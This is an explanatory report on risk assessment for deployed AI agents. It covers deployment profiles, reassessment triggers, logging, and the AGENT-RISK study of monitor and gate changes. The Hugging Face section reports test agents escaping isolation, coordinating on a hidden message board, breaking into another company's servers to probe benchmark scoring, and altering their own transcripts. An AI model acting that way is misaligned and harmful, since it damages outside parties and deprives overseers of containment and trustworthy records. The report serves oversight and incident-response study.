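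Their answer, set out in a working draft dated September 2026, is a profile for each agent as a particular organisation has deployed it. The profile makes a claim that tests can disprove: the agent works reliably within a stated boundary. For a deployment D, the boundary is

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

T is the agent's degree of autonomy, O is the setting it operates in, A⁺ and A⁻ are the types of action it may and may not take, and C is the set of controls around it. The full profile adds evidence, minimum test results, the conditions under which the claim remains valid, and details of who issued it.

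The benefit agent probably does not qualify for the tier in which a person approves every material action, though the office could easily choose that tier because a caseworker confirms each suspension. The agent sends letters without approval, and a letter can reveal a relative's earnings. Hsu and colleagues classify an agent by how people actually supervise it, whatever its settings, so the agent would also fail to qualify if approval logs showed that caseworkers accepted everything within seconds.

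Their list of 12 types of action also separates permissions that GovTech's register would probably group together. Placing a hold on money is partly reversible, while moving money is irreversible. If the office let the agent restart payments, that would add a more serious type of action, which would normally void the profile. So would using the agent in a new setting, removing a critical control, or changing the model in a way that could alter tested behaviour. Smaller changes might need only partial retesting.

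A profile also records whether each entry came from a measurement, the live configuration, a document or a named person's statement, or has no source. If a policy describes an agent as read-only but its login also lets it change data, the profile shows the conflict. The three levels of assurance cover claims that the organisation only asserts, claims it has tested, and claims that an independent assessor has tested. The overall level is the lowest among the four parts of the boundary, so thorough tests of an agent's actions can't raise it if the controls are untested.

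Writing 20,000 profiles by hand would be impractical. Hsu and colleagues suggest that a platform on which staff build agents should have its own profile, with limits that its software enforces on every agent. Each agent's profile can then refer to the platform's, and software can fill in much of it from the platform's settings. The drawback is that a single breach of the platform's limits invalidates the profile of every agent that depends on them. This is justified, since one faulty login template could affect all of those agents.

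The profile also records the range of people the agent affects, which AgentRiskBOM leaves out. The profile is still a proposal, and its authors have an interest in its adoption through MLCommons, the non-profit that sponsors it.

#### What US regulators leave out

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), issued with two other US banking regulators on 17 April 2026, describes good practice for validating models, monitoring them and keeping an inventory of them. The guidance is not binding and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

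Excluding agents from SR 26-2 is defensible because the guidance defines a model as a complex method for producing quantitative estimates, and its checks mostly concern whether those estimates are sound. A bank could confirm that an agent estimates credit risk accurately without noticing that the agent can also close accounts. Still, it is odd that a conventional credit-scoring model belongs in the inventory the guidance describes, while the guidance does not cover an agent that acts on the model's score.

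The same footnote says that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for systems outside the guidance. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell concludes that agents remain subject to the general expectations for banks. According to Davis Polk, another law firm, the regulators also committed to asking for information about banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future".

Mike Hsu, who formerly led the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the three regulators, argues with his colleagues that the exclusion leaves a gap in what supervisors expect. The regulators could fill part of that gap without settling how to validate an agent. A list of each bank's agents, with their owners, tools and permissions, would let examiners ask about the most powerful ones first.

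### What should trigger a new assessment

An organisation should reassess an agent when a change could make a new harm possible, make a known harm more likely or more serious, or make the existing evidence unreliable. The benefit office could use the following rules, which draw on the changes that Hsu and colleagues, Dutta and Moharir, and the cyber security agencies consider important.

| Change | Example | Response |
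|---|---|---|
| New action or wider permission | The agent may restart payments | New assessment before the change |
| Weaker control | The daily cap rises from 20 suspensions to 200 | New assessment before the change |
| New purpose, setting or group of people | The office adds disability benefits | New assessment before the change |
| New delegation | The agent passes difficult cases to another agent | New assessment covering both agents |
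| New model or instructions | The supplier updates the language model | Repeat the tests before use; new assessment if behaviour could differ |
| Changed tool | The income register returns a resident's employer as well as earnings | Check the new data and retest the affected steps |
| Growing memory | The agent has added 1,000 notes since the last check | Repeat a fixed set of test cases |
| Unexpected results | More than six wrongful suspensions in a year, or approvals within seconds | Restrict the agent and reassess |
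| Minor correction | Someone fixes a spelling mistake in a standard letter | Update the inventory |

Memory needs a numerical trigger because it grows with every case without anyone requesting approval. The 1,000-note threshold is arbitrary, and the office should lower it if the repeated tests start to give different results.

A series of small changes can also avoid every trigger. If the office raised the daily cap by two suspensions each month, no single increase would look important, but the cap would more than double within a year. The office should therefore compare the agent with the version it last assessed in full, not with last month's version.

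Some changes happen outside the office, such as when a supplier updates a model or the team that runs the income register alters what it returns. Contracts should require notice of such changes, and the office should regularly compare its inventory with the live settings in case no notice comes. As a further precaution, Hsu and colleagues suggest that a profile could expire automatically after a set number of days unless someone renews it using fresh information.

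If staff had to repeat the whole assessment every week, they would probably start copying the previous answers. Partial retests help, as does reusing logs that still apply to the changed agent.

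## Action logs as evidence: the AGENT-RISK study

An organisation that changes an agent usually has a long record of how the old version behaved. Some of its entries also apply to the new version, and reusing them is cheaper and safer than testing the change on real people. The organisation has to work out which entries these are and whether they are detailed enough to support a decision.

In the housing-benefit office, the action log for one invented case might look like this:

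| Time | Acting identity | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Benefit agent | Read an application | One form, two payslips |
| 09:14:05 | Benefit agent | Look up the claimant's adult son | Earnings missing from the form |
| 09:14:09 | Benefit agent | Propose a suspension | Waiting for a caseworker |
| 11:40:31 | Caseworker 7 | Confirm the suspension | Payment stopped |
| 11:40:33 | Benefit agent | Write to the claimant | Letter sent |

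The sequence is clear, but the entries don't show whether the register returned the right person's earnings. The office would have to add that later from appeals, complaints and caseworkers' corrections.

### How logging became a governance proposal

Programmers have long kept logs to find faults, and *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposed using them for governance too. The paper defined visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used, and assessed three ways of getting it. Agent identifiers show that an agent took part in an interaction, or which agent did. Real-time monitoring flags or blocks problems as they happen. Activity logs let people investigate problems afterwards.

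Monitoring doesn't require anyone to store data, but it can catch only what a monitor recognises at the time. Logs are better for harms that take months to appear or that involve several agents. Chan and colleagues also pointed out that two organisations can log the same tool call. The deployer's log shows how a tool affects the agent's behaviour, while the tool provider's log may show more about the tool's own effects. If the benefit office and the team that runs the payment system both kept logs, an auditor could look for suspensions that appear in only one.

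The 2024 proposal set out options and called for more research before anyone adopted them. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) went further and urged governments to support agent identifiers and work with developers to understand how agents behave. Noam Kolt, who also worked on the visibility paper, notes in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) that developers can design agents to record their own activity automatically, which human agents don't do, but that visibility remains limited, partly because agents work too fast and on too large a scale for traditional monitoring. The EU AI Act requires automatic logging for high-risk systems, but the requirement won't apply before December 2027.

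### Why each entry needs an identity

In NIST's *Back to the Future* (August 2026), Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo warn that people commonly share their own passwords and other credentials with agents. If the benefit agent used a caseworker's login, every row in the log above would name the caseworker. The confirmation entry would look the same whether a person had checked the case or the agent had approved its own proposal.

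Shared logins also make likelihood harder to estimate from the logs. For example, an agent and a caseworker might share a login that records 1,300 suspensions in a year, 1,200 proposed by the agent and 100 by the caseworker. If appeals reverse 12 of the 1,300 and the office can't tell who proposed those 12, the agent's error rate could be anything from zero to 1 per cent.

Fisher and Galluzzo recommend giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, and linking these to the person or system that operates it. A log entry can then show that the agent acted and on whose authority. They also advise against long-lived access keys because anyone who obtains such a key can use it. If a key is stolen, log entries made with it identify the key but not the person who used it. Organisations sometimes leave these keys unprotected in the logs themselves, where an attacker can find them.

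An agent with a separate identity may still not be working as intended, as the Australian Signals Directorate's example of a hijacked procurement agent shows. An approval entry may also record a request that nobody read, because of what Fisher and Galluzzo call "consent fatigue".

The OpenID Foundation (2026), which works on digital identity standards, told NIST in March that agents rely for fine-grained results on identity systems that are "still maturing". NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) outlined a project on agent identity and authorization in February in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). It has published a summary of the comments it received, but the project is still at the consultation stage, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

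### Estimating the risk of a change

Even a log with reliable identities describes only the agent that produced it. In October 2026, Yue Zhao and four colleagues presented AGENT-RISK, a framework for working out how much of an agent's risk can be established from its existing logs after the agent changes. Their paper, *agent-risk*, uses agents with two safeguards as its main example. A monitor, a second AI model, scores each proposed tool call for risk. Depending on the score, a gate runs the call, stops the whole episode (one recorded run of the agent), or refuses the call and lets the agent try something else.

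Suppose the benefit office adds a monitor and wants to know what would happen if its gate stopped the agent at a lower score. A live trial would show the effect, but it would affect real households. Testing on invented applications would be safer, but they might not resemble real cases. The office could instead use the logs it already has.

To use them, it first has to describe the system and the change precisely. Zhao and colleagues write this description as ℜ = (E, ℓ, K, C).

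| Part | What it specifies | Benefit agent |
|---|---|---|
| E, execution | How the agent, monitor, gate and surroundings work, including shared memory and any signs that a test is under way | Language model, five tools, case memory, daily cap on suspensions |
| ℓ, consequences | How to turn a finished episode into a loss | Wrongful suspension, breach of privacy, staff time |
| K, records | What the log keeps from each step | Tool calls and approvals, but not new notes in memory |
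| C, admissible changes | Which parts may change, when, by whom and using what information | The head of benefits may lower the gate's threshold |

E and ℓ together produce Kaplan and Garrick's triplets of scenario, probability and consequence. Zhao and colleagues added K because a deployer sees only part of what happened, and C because deployers keep changing their agents. A log can be sufficient for one change and useless for another, so the office has to name the change before judging the log.

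### Agree, stop or continue

The next step is to replay each logged episode under the new rule. This doesn't involve running the agent again. The analyst applies the new rule to the recorded inputs until it first gives a different result from the old one. Each episode then falls into one of three cases:

- **Agree:** the two rules never differ, so the logged outcome still applies.
- **Stop:** the new rule would have ended the episode. The old system never stopped there, so the organisation must declare how it will count a stop. In the study, a stopped episode is a failed task. It keeps any harm that came before the stop and adds none afterwards.
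- **Continue:** the new rule would have done something different and the agent would have carried on along a path the log does not contain. The analyst needs similar logged cases, new runs from a saved state, or a range from the best possible outcome to the worst.

Adding the cases together gives the risk of the changed system:

P_new(L ∈ B) = P_old(L ∈ B, agree) + E_old[b(B | h) × 1{stop}] + P_new(L ∈ B, continue)

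Here L is the loss in an episode, B is any set of losses of interest, such as all losses that include harm, and h is the history up to and including the stop. Theděclared probability of a loss in B after h is b(B | h). The indicator 1{stop} is 1 for episodes that the new rule stops and 0 for the rest, and E_old is the average over the old system's episodes. A good log and a declared value for stops determine everything except the last term.

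### A worked episode

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the method with a made-up episode of four tool calls, which the monitor scores 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. The old gate runs every call, while the new one stops the agent at any score above 0.94. For the benefit agent, the calls might be these:

| Call | Score | Old gate | New gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the application | 0.10 | Runs it | Runs it |
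| Look up an income | 0.20 | Runs it | Runs it |
| Suspend the payment | 0.97 | Runs it | Stops the agent |
| Send a letter | 0.30 | Runs it | Never receives it |

Suppose the log records the four scores and that the episode caused harm, but not when the harm occurred. The log would then be identical in two different cases. In one, the agent breached privacy before the stop by looking up a neighbour with the same name as the claimant, and the new gate would not have prevented the harm. In the other, the new gate would have prevented the harm, because the letter revealed the adult son's earnings to the rest of the household after the stop.

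Collecting more episodes doesn't make up for not knowing when harms occurred. Suppose the office has 1,000 logged cases. The new gate would make the same decisions as the old one in 900 of them, five of which were harmful. It would have stopped the other 100, and 12 of those were harmful at some point. If two of those 12 harms came before the stop, seven harmful cases would remain under the new gate. Without the timing, the office knows only that between five and 17 would remain. With 10,000 cases in the same proportions, the range would still be 0.5 to 1.7 per cent.

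If a gate refused the suspension and let the agent try again, the agent might ask the claimant for another payslip, or it might look for another way to stop the payment. The old log could not show which, however detailed it was, because the old gate never refused anything.

### What a log has to keep

Zhao and colleagues prove that a log is enough to determine how much the agreeing and stopped episodes contribute to the changed system's risk if and only if any two episodes that look the same in the log contribute the same amount. An agreeing episode contributes its logged loss, and a stopped one contributes its declared loss. A continuing episode contributes nothing yet, and the analyst counts it as unresolved.

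In symbols, let τ be a complete episode, g(τ) the part of it that the log keeps, and C(τ) its contribution. Let u(τ) be 1 if the episode is unresolved and 0 otherwise. The log is sufficient if and only if

g(τ) = g(τ′) implies C(τ) = C(τ′) and u(τ) = u(τ′)

for every pair of episodes τ and τ′ that could occur under the old rule.

In the first half of the proof, episodes that look alike always contribute equally, so the analyst can work out each contribution from the log. In the second half, two episodes τ and τ′ look alike but contribute differently. An agent that always produces τ and another that always produces τ′ then have the same logs but different risks under the new rule, so no calculation from the log can be right for both. This half allows for any conceivable behaviour by the old system. If the office has other reliable knowledge, such as that letters never cause harm, a thinner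 log may be enough.

The result requires both rules to be known and to give the same output whenever they receive the same input. It also rests on two assumptions that the logs themselves can't confirm:

- **Invariance** means that everything outside the declared change stays the same. A supplier that updates a language model without changing its name violates this assumption, as does a register that starts to return different data.
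- **No anticipation** means that nothing behaves differently because it has information about the change. An agent that reads about the new gate in its instructions might become more cautious, or less, before the gate does anything.

The AGENT-RISK study tested whether telling the agent about the gate made a difference on 400 matched tasks. The gate stopped 153 episodes when the agent's instructions didn't mention it and 181 when they did. Harm occurred in 10 episodes in each condition. The test doesn't show whether the agent was reacting to the gate or to a different prompt, but either way the old logs gave the wrong stopping rate. People can react to a gate too. If caseworkers know that one now screens the agent's proposals, they may check them less carefully, and last year's approval records would no longer describe what they do.

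### The experiment with 7,200 episodes

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on agents that carry out tasks by typing commands in a sandbox, a computer environment isolated from other systems. An episode counted as harmful if the agent broke any of four rules, which banned network access, changes to files outside two permitted folders, destructive commands outside those folders, and attempts to gain higher privileges. A program checked for violations after each call.

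The largest experiment began with a log of 7,200 episodes recorded under a gate that let every call run. The researchers considered two retry gates, which refuse a risky call and let the agent try again up to twice. They decided in advance to approve a gate only if the evidence showed with 95 per cent confidence that at most 25 per cent of episodes would be harmful and at least 37 per cent would succeed. They also fixed their predictions before reading the results of the live runs.

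| | Lenient gate | Strict gate |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which the gate would block a call | 14% | 41% |
| Harmful episodes, from the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Harmful episodes, with reruns | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harmful episodes in live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision, with reruns and in live runs | Reject | Approve |

The log alone was not enough to settle either decision, because both ranges include 25 per cent. The low end of each range assumes that the agent gives up after a refusal, and the high end assumes that it breaks a rule whenever it gets another chance. The log contained no refusals, so it could not rule out either extreme.

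The researchers had prepared for this by saving a copy of the sandbox before every call with a fairly high risk score. They went back to the copy from just before the first blocked call and ran only the rest of the episode. For the strict gate, the calculation was as follows:

| Type of episode | Number | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Gate would block nothing | 4,271 | 387 |
| Gate would block only the last possible step | 92 | 23 |
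| Agent would continue after a refusal | 2,837 | 730 |
| **Total** | **7,200** | **1,140, or 15.8%** |

Only the 2,837 episodes in the third row depended on what the agent did after a refusal.

The reruns led to the same decisions as the live tests. The predictions of harm were slightly too low for both gates and in two smaller experiments with retry gates. The largest gap was only 0.8 percentage points, but an organisation whose estimate is just below its limit should allow for it.

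Counting every refusal as a stop would have put the lenient gate's harm at 24.5 per cent, just below the limit, but the live figure was 28.8 per cent, which is above it. This matters for the benefit office, since an agent that can try again after a refusal may cause the same harm by a different route.

### What the reruns cost

The reruns used 31,706 calls to the agent, about half as many as a live test large enough to lead to both decisions at least 90 per cent of the time. Zhao and colleagues calculated the necessary number of live episodes afterwards. The comparison assumes that the log already exists. If the log's 102,779 calls are also counted, the live test would have used less than half as many calls as the log and reruns together.

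Using a log therefore saves calls only if the organisation already logs its agent's normal work and does not have to generate a log specially. It also avoids the harm a live test can do. Testing the lenient gate live in a benefit office would have harmed real claimants to show that the gate was not good enough.

The method also needs storage and planning. The researchers saved 16,456 states, which took up about 440 gigabytes. They later calculated that 6,332 of them (173 gigabytes) would have been enough to estimate harm for any gate of this type above a minimum threshold. If an office starts saving states only after it thinks of a change, it will have none from the past year.

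### The effect of one missing field

In separate tests of stopping gates, Zhao and colleagues measured how much an organisation loses by not recording when harm occurs. They calculated the certified harm ceiling, which is the lowest upper limit on the harm rate that the evidence supports with 95 per cent confidence.

| Log | Ceiling with the timing of harm | Ceiling without it |
|---|---|---|
| 300 sandbox episodes | 6.4% | 15.9% |
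| 1,000 sandbox episodes, in a repeat of the test | 5.1% | 11.1% |
| 1,400 sandbox episodes with a stronger agent | 25.3% | 35.3% |

The ceiling rose by a factor of 2.5 for the first log, 2.2 for the second and 1.4 for the third. In the smallest log, the researchers could show that at most 12 episodes would still have been harmful under the new gate, but without the timing they had to count 37. An organisation with a limit of 10 per cent could approve the gate using the fuller log but not the thinner one, even though the agent and its behaviour were the same.

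A separate field for the timing of harm isn't always necessary. AGENT-RISK reconstructed that timing from logged tool calls in all 1,200 episodes of a simulated airline booking system, because the calls completely determined the state of the database. The table below applies the study's findings on stopping gates to the benefit office.

| Field | Use | When the office could leave it out |
|---|---|---|
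| Monitor's scores | Finding where the new gate would act | The monitor gives the same scores when someone runs it again |
| Harm at each step | Separating harm before a stop from harm after it | The office can reconstruct the timing from other records |
| Cost at each step | Working out the cost before a stop | Another field determines it |
| Inputs, random seeds and server settings | Running the agent again | The change depends only on logged fields, such as the scores |
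| Old gate's decisions | None in this calculation | Always, for this purpose |

The last row shows that the purpose is narrow. The replay doesn't need the old gate's decisions because they follow from the scores, but an investigator would want them in case the gate had not applied its threshold correctly.

### New models and shared memory

Replay works best for changes to a gate. When the researchers gave the same inputs to a different language model, it reproduced none of 99 logged episodes. The agent's original model reproduced all 99, but only two after the researchers changed the low-level software that ran it. After a supplier's update, the benefit office should therefore assume that its old logs are very weak evidence of how the new model will behave, though it could still use them to choose cases for new tests.

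Shared memory can make tests that start with clean files inaccurate. In another experiment, one agent worked on a task and a second agent then took over its files. The second agent broke the rules in 11.5 per cent of these relays, but in 17.8 per cent of tests that began with clean files. Tests that began with a copy of the first agent's files produced a rate close to that of the relays. The benefit agent similarly inherits its own earlier notes, so tests with an empty case memory could overstate or understate its errors.

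Both agents broke the rules in 8.5 per cent of relays, compared with the roughly 2 per cent expected if their failures had been independent. An office that tested two agents separately and multiplied their error rates could badly underestimate how often both fail on the same case.

### From a sandbox to a benefit office

The experiments are careful, but their setting is much simpler than a benefit office. Most took place in one sandbox, where the agents often failed at their tasks. The agents came from a single family of models and were not trying to evade oversight. An agent that recognised the monitor and worked around it might behave quite differently after a refusal.

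The definition of harm is also convenient for logging because a program can detect a forbidden command at once, although it may miss some. The benefit office may learn that a suspension was wrong only when an appeal succeeds months later, and it may never learn that a family borrowed money at high interest to pay the rent. To record when harm occurred, the office would have to connect each successful appeal to the tool call that caused the suspension. Chan and colleagues point out that, for this reason, logs may have to outlast the agent.

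Stopping an agent is not harmless in a benefit office either. If the gate stops the agent halfway through a new claim, a family may wait weeks for its first payment. Zhao and colleagues show how much this assumption can matter. In their log of 1,000 episodes, the gate stopped 372 before any harm occurred, and the estimated harm rate was 3.9 per cent. If each of those 372 episodes later led to harm with probability p, the rate would be

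0.039 + 0.372p

This exceeds 10 per cent once p is above about 0.16. The office could estimate p by following a sample of interrupted claims until a caseworker finished them.

The framework's calculations of how many reruns a decision needs assume that episodes are independent. That is reasonable for separate sandbox tasks, but one wrong note in the benefit agent's memory could affect dozens of later cases. Those cases would provide much less evidence than the same number of independent ones, so an office that ignored this would be too confident in its estimate.

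A saved state must also behave like the original. The researchers could copy a folder of files, but the benefit office can't return a claimant to her situation last March. It could restore a copy of its payment system and use invented replies from claimants, but this would introduce errors. Zhao and colleagues prove that beyond a certain size, such errors make reruns useless, no matter how many the office runs. Suppose 40 per cent of cases need reruns and the true harm rate is 9 percentage points below the limit. If the reruns could misstate the chance of harm by 22.5 points, the error could account for the entire gap (0.40 × 22.5 = 9).

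An organisation could also choose a definition of harm or a value for stops that favours the change it wants. The AGENT-RISK study recommends declaring both, along with the decision rule, before anyone sees the results. The benefit office could record all three in its risk register with a date, so that an auditor could check that they were declared before the results were seen.

### The privacy cost of fuller logs

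A log detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions also records details of people's lives. The benefit agent's log would contain incomes, family relationships and missed rent payments, including those of people who never applied for benefits. Chan and colleagues warn that if agents take over many everyday activities, information about agents may amount to information about their users, which governments or companies could use for surveillance. Some language model providers already offer business customers services that keep no logs, which protects confidentiality but leaves less evidence of what an agent did.

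Chan and colleagues suggest limiting how much detail each person can see and how many records they can open. A manager might see only monthly totals, and a researcher might see individual cases without names. An investigator could open a named case after giving a good reason. These limits reduce misuse by people with legitimate access, but they don't stop a thief who copies the whole log.

Collecting less in the first place is safer, and the sufficiency result helps an organisation decide what to leave out. To assess a new threshold for its stopping gate, the benefit office needs the monitor's scores and the timing of harm but not the son's earnings, and it can check this before deleting them. A caseworker handling an appeal does need the earnings, so the office might keep them in the case file, under stricter access rules, and leave them out of the risk assessment log.

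Retry gates are harder to assess without intruding on privacy, because the reruns require saved states. A copy of the agent's case memory from just before a risky call could contain notes on hundreds of households, and the office would make such copies many times a day. It could test with invented residents instead, though the tests would be somewhat less realistic. If it does save real states, it should keep only those it would need for a decision it is likely to make, and delete them once it has made that decision.

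## The July 2026 Hugging Face incident: harm outside the intended setting

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. The agents' logs became the main evidence of what went wrong.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that the company did not plan to release. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, also took part. From 8 July, agents meant to work alone exchanged messages on an improvised message board. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories,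 according to OpenAI's August technical report.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test was scoring them. They believed that a correct answer would fail unless they appeared to have found it by the intended route. OpenAI's scoring did not check for this, so the break-in could not have raised their scores.

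OpenAI's account emphasizes agents looking for solutions to their tasks more. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers would not stop an agent that is trying to find out how the scoring works.

### The intended setting and what happened

OpenAI's technical report contains the fullest public description of the intended setting. The report is declared evidence, and OpenAI wrote it after the incident, knowing which controls had failed.

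| | Intended setting, as OpenAI later described it | What happened | Not publicly known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | A routine test of hacking ability, with some safeguards off | Agents stuck on very hard tasks spent days looking for ways to cheat | Whether anyone had assessed the effect of impossible tasks |
| Capabilities and connections | No direct internet access; limited access to internal services; no contact between agents | Agents reached the internet, outside companies and each other | Whether an inventory showed everything the agents could reach indirectly |
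| Action history | Transcripts of each run; automatic security alerts | Warning signs from May onwards did not prevent the attack | What evidence supported the decision to restart testing on 7 July |
| Affected parties | Controls against unauthorised outbound traffic in general | Harm to Hugging Face, some of its users and people using two other services | Whether OpenAI had named any outside party that the test could harm |

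There appears to be no public copy of a risk assessment from before the test. OpenAI may have written one and kept it private.

Some useful facts about the context were available before the incident. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the benchmark's target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. The paper was already public, since the agents read it during the incident. OpenAI's own results showed that 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any of its models before July, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. An assessor who knew about the estimate and the unsolved tasks could have predicted that many agents would get stuck, though probably not that they would attack another company.

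The agents' persistence and teamwork should not have been a complete surprise either, because OpenAI had trained the internal model for both. The test was meant to measure how well the model could hack. An organisation running such a test can't choose its containment by assuming that the model's abilities are modest.

The entry on connections can be accurate and still mislead. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could reach shared internal services. OpenAI now accepts that blocking direct access is not enough when agents can reach such services. An inventory therefore has to include what each connected service can reach, which makes it longer and harder to maintain.

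After the incident, OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the instructions and software it uses for its coding product. In preliminary experiments, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell to less than 1 per cent of the baseline in some cases. This result supports assessing the whole system instead of the model alone. It doesn't show that the product is safe, because OpenAI designed the experiment after it knew what behaviour to look for.

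### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI's action history contained several signs of trouble before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

| Date | Event | What staff knew at the time, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training began leaving notes for each other | No sign that anyone noticed |
| About 26 May | Agents gained internet access that OpenAI had not intended | One internal team saw both the messages and the internet access |
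| 27 June | A security alert led to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff found an improvised message board and advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service | Leaders of the response did not know about the message board or its significance |
| 7 July | Testing resumed after repairs | OpenAI had not yet understood the wider problem with containment |

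On-call staff identified a message board on 27 June, but the leaders of the response were still unaware of it eight days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as missing warning signs and failing to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

A simple rule might have helped. Whoever approves a restart would first have to read every unresolved alert about the same test and record why it is safe to continue. This would slow research, and staff who see hundreds of harmless alerts might start approving restarts without reading them. But restarts after agents have taken over an internal service are rare enough to justify the delay.

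### The people and companies outside the test

Hugging Face was the main victim. Agents also copied private files belonging to some of its users, took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing platform, and used someone's account at a service that OpenAI calls "Organization 1". None of them had any part in the test, and a register listing only OpenAI's staff, models and customers would have omitted them all.

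Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the incident, said an agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face still had to remove the intruders and find out what they had taken. Assessors who consider only hostile intent would overlook this kind of incident.

The victim also discovered the problem first. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were involved until 20 July, after an alert about its own systems. Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation, and the two companies confirmed the connection by comparing their findings. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

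### What METR could reconstruct

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. They worked mainly from a copy of the main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and from about 1,300 transcripts, each covering one agent's actions and written reasoning.

The researchers matched messages to transcripts, which let them work out which agent had written each message, when agents joined the attack and how they divided the work. The reasoning also showed that agents recognised the attack as outside their task. Of 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent took part. To test how complete the records were, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action behind each one. They concluded that they had records of slightly over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

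That is very good coverage for an incident of this size, but the records had other weaknesses:

- **Falsified entries.** At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained entries that agents had altered. All the alterations that Wijk and colleagues found were small and obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones.
- **Lost history.** The July repairs erased the earlier message board. OpenAI says it preserved the old system's storage, but the investigators saw only one transcript from before the repairs.
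- **Missing times.** The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but none for individual actions, so the researchers had to estimate the order of events.
- **AI analysis.** Nobody could read all the transcripts in six days, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. It made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. They noticed no deliberate deception but were not confident that they would have detected it.

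Because transcripts were altered, an organisation should keep records of an agent's actions where the agent can't change them. Hugging Face's records were valuable partly because they came from another company.

OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and could remove non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the origins of the behaviour in training or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they considered whether their report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators, but they stand by their conclusions.

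Their report is therefore strong evidence of what the agents did, but it can't show whether OpenAI took reasonable precautions. METR has called for investigations that also cover the causes in training and the planned remedies. Such investigations could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

### The October 2026 key practices

In October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents exceed their authority. The document uses the government's term "super intelligence" (SI) for AI, and its definition of an SI agent would cover even the benefit office's agent.

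| Subject | What the agencies recommend | How it might have helped in July |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Collect, retain and analyse it (practice 5) | Investigators could have had the earlier message board as well as the later one |
| Restarting | Verify and strengthen containment first (practice 7) | OpenAI might have looked into the message board before 7 July |
| Affected parties | Coordinate with them (practice 8) and create a channel for their reports (practice 2.3) | The companies might have compared records before 20 July |
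| Notification | Notify the government (practice 9) and share information publicly (practice 10) | Other companies could have checked their systems sooner |

The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls, even if no outsider is affected. The takeover of an internal service that OpenAI found on 5 July would clearly qualify, and the activity behind the 27 June alert probably would too. A developer following the practices would have had reason to preserve evidence and consider whom to notify before the agents reached Hugging Face. OpenAI could not have followed the practices in July because the agencies had not written them yet.

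In a TechRadar opinion piece, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Ariel Parnes (2026) argues that the practices leave victims "dangerously exposed". Parnes has a commercial interest in this argument because he co-founded Mitiga, which sells services for detecting and responding to attacks on cloud systems.

The criticism is partly right. The practices include victims through practice 8 and the reporting channel, but the agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, and say that they may also apply to deployers. A company in Hugging Face's position belongs to none of these groups. The practices are also voluntary, so they give such a company no right to a warning, evidence or help. The reporting channel helps only victims who can work out whose agents attacked them.

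NIST has listed clearer responsibilities for model developers, deployers and users as future work, but an outside victim may be none of these. Compulsory rules may not fill the gap either. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the internal model that carried out most of the breach.

### California's lawsuit

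California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. The state alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Office of the Attorney General, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). It wants a court to order the company to change its practices and give up profits from the allegedly risky ones (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

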